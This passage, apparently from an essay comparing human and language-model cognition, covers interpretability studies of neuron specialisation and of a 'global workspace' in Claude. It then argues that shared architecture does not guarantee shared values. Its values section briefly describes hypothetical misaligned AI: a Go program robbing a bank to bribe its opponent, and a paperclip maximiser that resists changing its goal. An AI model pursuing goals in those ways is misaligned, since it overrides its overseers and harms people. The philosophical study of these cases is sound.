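where *z* is the neuron's activity and *L* measures how strongly the model prefers 3 to 1. Say a neuron's activity is 2.0 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, and each extra unit of activity raises the preference for 3 by 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that changes just as much but has no effect on the answer scores zero. So does a neuron that strongly affects the answer but has the same activity on both prompts.

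Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 1,300 neurons per task, two tasks would share about 300 neurons in the first case and about 75 in the second. Two random sets of that size would share only a few, so even arithmetic and social reasoning share far more neurons than expected by chance.

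The causal test changed the activity of one task's key neurons while the model did a different task. It set each neuron's activity to what it would have been on the other version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they weren't.

| Domain | Tasks | Associated brain network | Points lost on the domain's other tasks | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
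|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | Language network | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | Multiple demand network | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Intuitive physics network | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Theory of mind network | 7.9 | 2.0 |

In one example, a model was asked how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. When it lacked its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew the wrong conclusions.

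The separation is clearest for language and weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in the last two columns isn't statistically significant. The size of the losses also depends on the method, because the replacement values push the model towards a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used average values instead in one model, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, though the loss on other domains was still only 0.6. The separation also narrows when the comparison includes less important neurons. With the top 5% of neurons for each task, the overlap is 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Some of that narrowing follows mathematically from comparing larger sets, but the domains do seem to share much of the network and have a small number of specialised neurons each.

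### Is the pattern in the models or in the prompts?

Prompts about social situations resemble one another, so the neurons might just be sorting them by topic. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, a much smaller model that can represent the meanings of words but can't do most of the tasks. It got both prompts in a pair right 77% of the time on the language tasks and less than 10% of the time on the rest. Its neurons separated language from the other tasks but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Han and colleagues conclude that the finer divisions appear only in models that can solve the problems.

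The comparison is less decisive than it seems, because GPT-2 mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Attribution patching looks for the parts of a model that make its answers differ, so it will find little in a model that barely responds to the change between versions, however the model is organised. Testing a medium-sized model that solved about half the problems would be more informative.

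A second check compared the tasks by the wording of their prompts, using several standard measures of similarity. Grouping the tasks by their shared neurons produced four groups that matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping them by wording scored at most 0.39, so similar wording explains some of the pattern but not all of it. Format may explain a little more, since seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples.

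The comparison with brains is also indirect. Han and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't tested many of these tasks on people in a scanner, so they assigned some of them to a brain network based on what that network generally does. They also chose the tasks to represent four known networks, and a set that included music, navigation and cooking might group differently.

### Convergence or inheritance

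Han and colleagues interpret the likeness as convergence. Bats and birds evolved wings separately, which suggests that wings are a good way to fly. If brains and language models separately arrived at the same division of labour, that division may be a good way to organise thinking about many things. According to one theory, brains specialise because using fewer neurons for each task saves energy. Nothing in a language model's training penalises it for using more neurons, so saving energy can't be the only reason to specialise. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons prevent interference. If a network uses the same neurons for grammar and arithmetic, training that improves its arithmetic may damage its grammar.

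Bats and birds evolved flight independently, but language models learned from text that people wrote. That text is divided into textbooks, novels, manuals and computer programs, and people presumably used specialised brain networks to write it. A model that learned to continue the text might also learn these divisions. Its organisation would then resemble the brain's because it learned from human writing.

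GPT-2 shows that training on human text isn't enough to produce the finer divisions. This result fits both inheritance and convergence, because a small network may be unable to absorb what a large one can. Networks that never saw human text provide better evidence. Han and colleagues cite an image-recognition network that developed separate parts for faces and objects, and small networks that were trained on several tasks and developed groups of neurons for particular tasks. These examples make it likely that networks specialise whenever they have to do different things.

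It is harder to show that language models would draw the same boundaries as people without learning from human writing. If grammar, arithmetic and reasoning about feelings need different computations, any capable learner might separate them. But a learner from another world might group arithmetic with music, or have no use for a distinction between physical and social reasoning. Researchers could test this by training models on artificial text with different patterns, such as making every calculation depend on what a character believes. If the boundary between formal and social reasoning disappeared, that would suggest the original boundary came largely from how people write.

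People and AI systems can share an organisation even if the AI systems acquired it by learning from people, just as a child can share her mother's nose by inheriting it. But systems that learned from people can't provide independent support for the further claim that every intelligent system must be organised this way.

### Specialised parts and the Common Model

These results seem to conflict with the Common Model of Cognition. Its designers assume that a few general components are enough for both language and reasoning about other people's minds, without a dedicated module for either. Han and colleagues report separate neurons for the two abilities in language models and cite separate networks for them in the brain.

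The conflict might be resolved if the specialisation is learned, and therefore belongs to the mind's content and not to its architecture. It is certainly learned in language models, since engineers don't reserve any neurons for grammar. If we compare the human architecture with the network design, alone or together with the training algorithm, the language model has no language module and the conflict disappears.

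It is less clear how far experience shapes the brain's organisation. Han and colleagues note that almost every healthy brain shows the same broad divisions, which would be surprising if experience alone produced them. But the brain is also flexible. Some people process language mainly in the right hemisphere with no apparent impairment, and children who lose a whole hemisphere to surgery can grow up with close to normal abilities. People also understand computer code mainly with the multiple demand network, a general-purpose system that can't have evolved for code. Perhaps the brain starts with a bias towards handling each kind of processing in a particular place, and experience determines the final arrangement.

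Even if experience produced the whole division, the Common Model's defenders could call it content, and so reconcile it with their model, only if they said which time span they meant. The system acquires the division over a childhood or a training run, but it stays fixed over an afternoon, as part of an architecture should. An adult's language network stays much the same through every conversation she has, and a trained model's neurons likewise keep their specialities while people use it.

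Selective damage isn't enough to show that the mind has separate modules, because a person could also lose just one kind of content from a shared memory. If the shopper lost only the words in her declarative memory, she would be unable to speak but could still add, even though the Common Model has no language module. A better test is whether the domains compete for the same central step. Suppose she follows a friend's story while adding up her bill. The Common Model predicts that the two tasks will have to take turns whenever both need an action selected, whereas modules with their own control could work at the same time.

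In a language model, the counterpart of that central step would be a mechanism needed in every domain. Attribution patching is poorly suited to finding it. Any neuron with the same activity on both versions of a prompt scores zero, so the method would miss a mechanism that works identically on "132 − 129" and "130 − 129". It finds the neurons that carry the information that differs between the two versions, which is closer to content than to architecture. Han and colleagues' results therefore neither support nor rule out a general mechanism that serves all four domains.

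Another difference is that Han and colleagues divide the mind by subject matter, while the Common Model divides it by job, such as storing facts or selecting actions. A system can be organised both ways, as a hospital has separate wards for hearts and bones but one pharmacy. To test the Common Model, researchers would have to look for neurons that store facts and others that choose the next step, whatever the subject.

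### Global workspace theory

In neuroscience, global workspace theory describes specialised parts of the brain working alongside a general hub. Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the version they helped to develop. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors, for example for recognising faces or keeping one's balance, which work in parallel and without awareness. The workspace holds a small selection of their results and broadcasts it to all of them. When a shopper adds two prices, she is aware of the running total but not of how she recognised the digits on the tag.

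A person can report information in the workspace, reason with it and act on it. Philosophers call this *access consciousness*. Whether having the information also feels like something is a separate question, about *phenomenal consciousness*.

In the neuronal version of the theory, cells with long-range connections carry the broadcast. If a sight or sound is strong enough, brain activity suddenly grows and spreads about a quarter of a second later, an event called *ignition*. A slightly weaker stimulus causes only a brief response in the specialised areas. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes triggers ignition and sometimes doesn't, but rarely produces an intermediate response.

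Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that something with many of these properties has formed inside Claude, the company's language model. Nobody designed it, and it is present before developers fine-tune the model to behave as an assistant.

### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put the contents of their workspace into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for activity that makes Claude more likely to say a particular word, either at once or later. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the list of numbers at one layer, *h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>, alters the list at the final layer. They average this effect over all current and later positions in a thousand texts:

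*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub>/∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>.

They then apply the model's usual conversion from final-layer numbers to words, which produces a ranked list of the words that the activity at layer *ℓ* tends to promote.

The averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. Suppose a pattern of activity raises the score for "spider" by 3 in a text about webs, by 1 in a nature guide and by 2 in a horror story. Its average effect is 2, so the lens will associate it with "spider". If a second pattern raises the score by 3 in the first text and lowers it by 3 in another, its average effect is zero.

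Each word has its own pattern, and only about 25 of these patterns are noticeably active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the activity that can be made by combining a small set of these patterns. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and its contents are meaningful only from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the output.

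### Five properties of a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues tested for five properties of people's accessible thoughts, mostly by replacing the pattern for one word with the pattern for another and leaving the rest of the model's activity unchanged.

| Property | What they did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Asked Claude to think of a sport, then replaced "soccer" with "rugby" | Claude named rugby |
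| Deliberate control | Asked Claude to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting | "Orange" appeared in the J-space, though not in the text |
| Reasoning | Replaced an unstated step on the way to an answer | The answer usually changed to match |
| Flexible use | Made the same replacement under different questions | The answers matched the new word in 76 of 192 trials |
| Selectivity | Replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude worked on a Spanish passage | Claude named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish |

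The first result follows partly from the method, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose the patterns for their effect on words. They therefore compared the J-space part of the model's representation of a concept with the rest. The J-space part accounts for only 6–7% of the variation in that representation, but replacing it put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest did so in only 5%.

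The reasoning experiments provide more evidence about procedure. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space as it works out the answer, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such replacements produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

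Replacing the pattern for "spider" worked at earlier layers than replacing the pattern for "8", by about 17% of the network's depth. The model therefore seems to identify the animal first and then use it to find the number of legs. If the "spider" pattern already contained some of the pattern for "8", so that replacing it inserted a new answer directly, both replacements should have worked at the same layers.

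Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 without writing any working. In the J-space, 21 reaches the top of the list first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last layers. The depth at which a number appears can thus be used as response time is used with people, and here it reveals a series of steps like those the shopper would take. But the expression determines the order of the steps, and within each step the model may do something quite unlike what people do. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work by the same group in which a model's description of how it had added had little to do with how it had actually done so.

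Flexible use has the weakest support of the five. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes replacing "France" with "China", after which Claude gives China's capital, language, continent and currency. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the same method succeeded in 40% of trials, or 53% at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens may not capture how the model represents them.

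### What Claude can do without its J-space

If the J-space is a workspace, removing it should impair tasks that require thought but not automatic ones. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active word patterns at each position in the text, across a band of layers. They kept the pattern for any word Claude was about to say, to avoid blocking the answer itself.

Accuracy fell most on questions that required two steps, like the one about the spider, and was nearly zero with the widest band of layers removed. Claude also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at completing analogies, summarising, translating, decoding a simple cipher, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets. It remained about as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and finding an answer in a passage.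 Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less if it could write out its working, which left it with less to keep in mind, like a person using pencil and paper.

The two groups divide roughly as the theory would predict, but there are some odd cases. Translating a familiar phrase and recalling trivia often take people no effort, yet both depended on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues respond that one could define an automatic task for a language model as any task that doesn't need the J-space. That would make the prediction true by definition, unless researchers classified the tasks beforehand, perhaps by whether people can do them while distracted.

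A more controlled experiment avoids this problem by using the same information in different tasks. Language models keep track of how many characters a line contains because this helps them predict where it will end. When Claude was just continuing a passage, the count did not appear in its J-space, and replacing numbers there didn't change where it broke the line. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude how long the lines were, the count did appear, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. People can similarly start to attend to something they normally do without thinking, such as breathing.

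### How closely it resembles the human workspace

Anthropic invited commentaries from neuroscientists, philosophers and researchers who study the insides of language models. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary carries particular weight because they know the human evidence as well as anyone, though they have a stake in the theory and are "delighted" that it guided the study. They accept that the J-space resembles the human workspace in several ways. Its contents are reportable and selective, many parts of the network can use them, and deliberate reasoning depends on them while routine processing does not. They regard this as clear evidence of *global availability*, one of two abilities they require of a conscious machine. They see only preliminary signs of the other, *self-monitoring*, such as the word "damn" appearing in the J-space after Claude has failed to suppress a thought.

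In their first draft, they objected that the study had not demonstrated ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment that blended the input for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the model's activity varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the J-space begins, the activity stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The switch appeared in the model's activity as a whole, though it sharpened somewhat sooner in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues still say it is unclear whether entry into the J-space is as sharply competitive as ignition in the brain.

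Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active concepts was too many, since people can usually hold three or four items in working memory. Further tests suggested that the number overstates the J-space's capacity. After Claude read the single word "shark", the J-space also contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean", which are arguably parts of one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Asking Claude to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic made its arithmetic only moderately worse, whereas people often find such combinations very hard.

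They also suggested testing whether the J-space helps the model resist an automatic response. Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country or any other country. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked for the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different one. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex suppresses habitual responses.

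The brain's workspace still differs from a transformer in that it keeps itself active through loops of connections, so a person can hold a thought for as long as she likes and has spontaneous thoughts when nothing is happening. In a transformer, information passes through the layers once for each token. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a deep enough stack of layers can do the same work as a loop that runs a limited number of times, and that the model can continue for longer by writing tokens and reading them back. This is a fair answer if we are comparing procedures, since the mapping condition allows successive steps to happen in one place or several, but the model still has no activity between requests.

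Information that leaves a person's working memory is often lost, but Claude can use attention to retrieve its earlier activity in full, including what has left the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of particular conversations. They also expect the brain to have cells dedicated to the workspace, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else, but they consider this difference irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious.

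The study also does not show that the rest of Claude consists of specialised processors, which are half of the theory. The neurons that Han and colleagues found may be such processors. If they are, information should pass between them through the J-space. Removing the J-space should then affect problems that combine physical and social reasoning, such as whether someone will be upset that her glass vase fell on a stone floor, more than problems that need only one kind. Researchers could test this on the models that Han and colleagues used, because the weights of those models are public.

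Gurnee and colleagues have published their code, and the website Neuronpedia hosts a version of the lens for open models. Independent groups can use these to test whether other companies' models have a J-space with the same properties. They can't repeat the interventions on Claude itself without Anthropic's help, because its weights are private.

Inheritance is an even more serious rival explanation here than it was for the four domains. People write down what they can put into words, so the text Claude was trained on is largely a record of the contents of human workspaces. A network that learned to predict this text might well learn to store its intermediate results as words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest instead that language models store them as words because words are all they can produce. They predict that models able to generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace. If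 such a model did this even for problems that people normally describe in words, that would favour their explanation.

### Access without a verdict on experience

These findings concern access, meaning which information Claude can report and use. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Anthropic states that the results don't show whether it feels anything. Whether the findings count as evidence of consciousness depends on the theory one starts from. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something is nothing more than its entering the workspace, so for them evidence of access is evidence of consciousness. Seth, who thinks consciousness depends on being alive, could accept every experimental result and still deny that Claude is conscious. Someone who is certain that Claude feels nothing could even take the J-space as a refutation of global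 workspace theory.

Claude's descriptions of its experience don't help to choose between these views. When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the J-space and asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness, it still wrote fluently, but in a flatter and more mechanical way. Its descriptions of other people changed in the same way. Asked to imagine someone opening a letter after years of silence, it wrote something closer to a log of events. The J-space evidently helps Claude to write about feelings in general, so the change in how it describes itself doesn't show the loss of an inner life.

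## The argument that shared structure does not fix values

Suppose researchers established that an AI system and a person have the same kinds of memory, the same basic operations and the same kind of workspace. They would know how both pursue their goals, but not whether the goals are the same. The argument that the goals could differ has four steps.

1. An architecture has mechanisms for storing goals and learning from rewards, but it doesn't specify which goals or which rewards.
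2. The same architecture can work with many different goals and rewards.
3. Two systems with different goals and rewards can come to pursue different things.
4. Sharing an architecture therefore doesn't guarantee sharing values.

The first step nearly follows from the definition of content, which includes a system's goals. Critics have the most reason to question this step, because people don't get their rewards from a programmer.

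### Two identical learners

ACT-R's rule for updating utilities illustrates the second and third steps. Two hypothetical learners can each share a cake or keep it. Both use this rule to update the utility of each action, with a learning rate of 0.2 and starting utilities of 0. The first learner receives a reward of 10 for sharing and 0 for keeping, and the second receives the reverse.

Each reward of 10 closes a fifth of the gap between the current utility and 10. The first learner's utility for sharing therefore rises to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, and after *n* tries it is 10(1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>). After ten tries of each action, the two learners rank the actions in opposite orders.

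| | Utility of sharing | Utility of keeping |
|---|---|---|
| First learner | 8.9 | 0 |
| Second learner | 0 | 8.9 |

The two programs are identical line for line. They would also pass any test of strong equivalence, since they learn at the same speed and by the same steps.

Nothing in the rule represents reward as a goal, so the rule gives no reason to say that both learners value reward and disagree only about how to get it. A reward is a number that changes the learner's utilities, and the utilities determine what it does. Even if we did describe both learners as seeking reward, they would agree only in the sense that two people agree if each wants whatever she happens to like, and the learners would still disagree about the cake.

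### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known claim of this kind is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. He allows a few exceptions, such as that a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

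The no-guarantee claim is much weaker than Bostrom's thesis, since one pair of systems with the same architecture and different values is enough to establish it. It also doesn't depend on the thesis. If great intelligence always led to kindness, the thesis would be false, but two learners as simple as these could still value cake differently. The thesis wouldn't be enough to prove the claim, either. Even if agents of any intelligence could have any goal, each goal might require its own architecture, in which case systems with the same architecture would always share their goals.

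Neither claim establishes how likely an AI system is to have bad values. *A tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee morality and then using it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. The same mistake is easy to make about shared architecture. Two dice aren't guaranteed to total less than twelve, but they usually do. Similarly, most machines with a human architecture might have human values even though the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

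### The innate part of the brain

The main reply to the no-guarantee argument denies its first step. Nobody chose a shopper's rewards the way we chose the learners'. Sugar tasted good to her, and pain felt bad, before she had learned anything about either. If what she finds rewarding is part of the fixed structure of her mind, a machine with the same complete structure would find the same things rewarding.

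Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes in detail how such a structure might work. His *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026) divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its output is useless at first, and it learns everything from experience. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified instincts. Among other things, it sends the Learning Subsystem the reward signals that determine which behaviour gets stronger.

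According to Byrnes, this explains why people and squirrels behave so differently even though their cortexes learn in vaguely similar ways. To simplify, a person's brainstem might reward her for gaining status, while a squirrel's rewards it for burying nuts. Similarly, one machine-learning program can master chess or Go, depending on the data and reward it receives. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* uses his division. Its author had already proposed that evolution built many specialised signals to train different parts of the cortex.

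The steering part can't contain all of a person's goals, because it has no access to concepts such as debt. When a shopper resolves to pay off her credit card, her goal comes from both innate drives and what she has learned about money. But Byrnes thinks every motivation ultimately depends on the steering part. He compares ethics to being told that you ought to put pebbles in your ears. You would keep asking why until the answer mentioned something you already cared about. He thinks that for ethics, the answers end with innate social drives, such as sympathy and a sense of fairness.

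Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require these social drives. He says high-functioning sociopaths can answer questions about what is honourable or just, but the answers don't motivate them. He relies partly on having known a couple of such people, which is thin evidence about sociopaths in general. Still, even one person who understood ethics perfectly and didn't care about it would show that understanding doesn't guarantee caring.

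Engineers who copied the human brain might therefore copy only part of what produces human values. Byrnes expects a machine to need some innate drives to become intelligent, such as curiosity and perhaps a tendency to attend to speech. It wouldn't need affection or guilt, and nobody yet knows how the brain produces them. A drive to increase a bank balance, which no animal has, would be easy to program. Byrnes concludes that, by default, machines that learn as the brain does will have motives quite unlike ours. His argument concerns machines with an explicit reward function. Language models get most of their training from predicting text, so how far the argument applies to them depends on how much of human values a system can learn from text.

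### Culture and the history of rewards

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, gives culture a much larger role. In his account, human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language, such as "fair" or "loyal". A child hears adults use these words to praise and blame, and her cortex learns to predict which actions they will call good. Praise and punishment then attach feelings to the concepts. Her innate drives largely determine what she does when she is hungry, but they give her little guidance when she is fed and safe. She then asks herself what she *should* do and answers from what her culture has taught her.

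Millidge also suggests that learned concepts can act as rewards. The cortex sends signals to the brain's reward system, which is how someone can stop being afraid of a snake once they recognise that it is only a photograph. The same kind of signal might make the thought of having been fair rewarding in itself. The brain would then train itself partly on rewards that came from its culture. Feelings could also spread between concepts that people often hear together. A shopper who keeps hearing "local" alongside "honest" may come to approve of local produce without a separate reason.

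He calls the account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. If it is roughly right, an AI system trained on human writing should learn human value *concepts*, whether or not its network resembles a brain. Whether it also acts on them depends on how its training connects those concepts to its choices. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks a machine without the relevant drives could know everything about fairness and remain indifferent to it. They disagree mostly about how far learned values can operate independently of innate rewards.

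Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, emphasises the order and circumstances in which rewards arrive. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner then worked, describes a person's values as "shards", each of which influences her decisions in particular contexts. For example, when someone tells a joke and her friend smiles, the smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After many such events, she has a shard that influences her when friends are around, and she may come to value the friendship itself.

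Two learners can therefore end up with different values even if they have the same reward function. Suppose both now receive a reward of 10 for sharing the cake and 5 for keeping it, start again with utilities of 0, and always repeat whichever action has the higher utility so far. If the first learner happens to share, its utility for sharing rises to 2, so it keeps sharing, and after ten tries the utility is 8.9. If the second happens to keep the cake, its utility for keeping rises to 1. It then keeps the cake every time, reaching a utility of about 4.5 after ten tries, and never learns that sharing brings twice the reward. ACT-R's random fluctuations would eventually lead it to try sharing, but people can avoid a food or an activity for life after a bad first experience.

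Shard theory still leaves a role for brain structure. If a child had a dog's brain, she would enjoy different tastes and might never learn to talk, so the events that shaped her values would be different too. The theory plays down any influence of structure apart from its effects on rewards and abilities. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, objects that the theory neglects top-down influences on learning, which may make value learning less local. For instance, if the joke-teller already believes that her friend smiles at everyone, she may learn very little from the smile. What someone learns from a reward would then depend on the whole system that interprets it, not just on the sequence of rewards.

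### Is the reward function architecture?

Whether the main reply succeeds depends on what we count as architecture.

| What the two systems share | What can still differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning mechanisms only | Rewards, experience and culture | The learners with opposite rewards |
| Learning mechanisms and innate rewards | Experience and culture | The learners that began with different actions |
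| All of these, and everything they have learned | Only what happens next | An exact copy of a person |

There is a good case for counting the innate part of the human reward function as part of the architecture, because it stays much the same while a person's knowledge and goals change, as an architecture must. The learners with opposite rewards would then have different architectures, and so would a person and a squirrel. The first step of the argument would need qualifying, since this architecture would specify some rewards. But the conclusion would hold, because the learners that began with different actions had the same rewards and learning rule and still came to prefer different things.

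Only the case in the last row comes close to guaranteeing shared values, because there one system's values are copied from the other's. Bostrom discusses a similar case, in which engineers scan a human brain and run it as software. He thinks the result might inherit the person's motives, although copying errors could corrupt them.

Including rewards in the architecture also makes it harder to establish that humans and machines share one. Timings, slips and ablations may show that two systems store and retrieve facts in the same way without showing what either finds rewarding. ACT-R's utility rule is part of its architecture, but the modeller usually supplies the rewards. The Common Model covers little of emotion and social cognition, where many of the relevant human drives presumably belong. A machine could therefore fit either theory closely and have no sympathy. Someone who counts rewards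 as part of the architecture can't predict a machine's values from evidence that it shares the other parts.

### Can reason settle what to want?

Some philosophers think that values depend partly on reason, so any sufficiently rational agent would come to share some of them. Immanuel Kant held that greater rationality brings better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Moral realists believe that moral facts exist independently of what anyone wants, and some add that an agent who fully grasped these facts would be moved to act on them. David Hume, by contrast, held that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire.

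In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) develop a related objection to Bostrom. They accept that a system that is only good at finding means to given ends could have almost any goal. But people are also intelligent in a wider sense, because they can reconsider their goals. An adult playing chess with a child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and so let the child win. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a generally intelligent machine couldn't do the same.

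Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary program that is superhuman at Go. People who fear such a program suppose it could work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent. They ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. If the program can think about anything relevant to its goal, Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose it wouldn't think about the goal itself.

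*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would rarely change that goal. Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible and considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce, and by that standard keeping its present goal is nearly always better. It might switch if a more powerful machine offered it a mountain of paperclips for doing so, but it would still be switching to get more paperclips.

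This reply is most convincing for a machine with a single, clearly defined goal. People have many conflicting goals and often aren't sure what they want, so they can criticise some of their values in light of others. Häggström attributes this flexibility to human confusion, not to greater intelligence. A machine with a humanlike architecture might share this flexibility, and would then be more open to persuasion than the paperclip machine. But it would still have to start from values it already had. If one such machine began with sympathy and another without it, reflection might make each more consistent without bringing their values closer together.

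Moral realists can answer that a standard of value needn't come from the agent's present goals. Häggström leaves this possibility open. Bostrom argues that his thesis could survive even if moral facts were intrinsically motivating, because a machine might be superb at planning but lack the ability to grasp them. *The domain of orthogonality* argues instead that such facts would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. The disagreement is partly about whether a mind could be extremely good at discovering every other kind of fact but systematically miss moral ones.

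We don't need to settle this to judge whether a shared architecture guarantees shared values. If Kant is right, any two fully rational agents would share values, even if their architectures were completely different. A shared architecture would then guarantee shared values only if it made both systems fully rational. The human architecture doesn't seem to make people fully rational, and the Common Model assumes only bounded rationality. Both of our learners do meet a weaker requirement of reason, which is consistent preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay repeatedly to swap drinks and end up with the one she started with. Neither learner would do this, but their values still differ, since one shares the cake and the other keeps it.

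### Are human values an accident?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, take nearly the opposite view to Kant's. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they argue that our values depend on particular events in human evolution and culture. They begin by asking why people wince when they see a stranger drop a rock on his own toe. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and could use their own brains as rough models of other people's. The machinery for imagining other people's feelings wasn't fully separate from the machinery for having feelings, so imagining someone else's pain hurt a little. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this helped produce empathy, although they admit the real history is probably more complicated.

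This shortcut works only because human brains are much alike. An AI system that learns to predict people from outside has no toes or pain signals to start from. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without blood. They add that different aliens might have evolved to measure how closely they were related and help only their relatives, and so might never have developed a more general kindness.

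Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think the belief that God made all people equal played an important part in ending most slavery, and they doubt that every possible history would have led people to the same view. They also don't think raising an AI system like a child would solve the problem, because the effects of upbringing on people depend on how it interacts with the human brain.

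Their critics can reply that some values may be useful to almost any social creature. Habits such as keeping promises and punishing cheats could evolve more than once, as wings did. Bostrom himself says that intelligent social aliens might show loyalty to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputations. This argument makes human values look less accidental, but it applies best to creatures that have to live with equals over many generations. A machine that could copy itself, or that had no need of allies, might not be under pressure to develop such values.

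A second reply is that an AI system can acquire the results of human history without repeating it. A child born today can learn to oppose slavery without living through the centuries in which people came to oppose it. If Millidge is right about the role of language, a system trained on human writing can at least learn the concepts in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the child already has a human brain, which makes her inclined to care about what she is taught. Their account therefore implies that a humanlike brain is an important part of the explanation for human kindness, though not enough to produce it.

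### Guarantee, influence and teaching

People who disagree about whether architecture matters for values may be thinking of three different claims. One is that a shared structure *guarantees* shared values. A single counterexample refutes this, and the learners are one whether or not we count their rewards as part of their architecture.

A second claim is that structure *influences* values. We can test this by changing the structure while keeping the rewards and experience the same. Suppose we give the first learner its original rewards but reduce its learning rate from 0.2 to 0.02. After ten tries, its utility for sharing is 1.8 instead of 8.9. If utilities also fluctuate at random, as they do in ACT-R, this learner will keep the cake more often than the original would. Its structure has affected how firmly it prefers sharing, even though nothing about sharing is built into it. Byrnes, Millidge,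 Pope and Turner, and Yudkowsky and Soares could all accept that structure has some influence, but they disagree about how much and about which parts matter.

The third claim is that a shared structure makes values easier to *understand or teach*. This can be true even when the values are opposed. The second learner, for example, has come to value keeping at 8.9 and sharing at 0. A teacher who knows its learning rule can reverse the rewards and predict that, if the learner continues to try both actions, sharing will overtake keeping on the third try of each, by 4.88 to about 4.57. She doesn't have to learn by the same rule herself, but if she does, she may know from experience what will work. Parents have this advantage when they teach a child to share, because they have found a friend's smile rewarding themselves.

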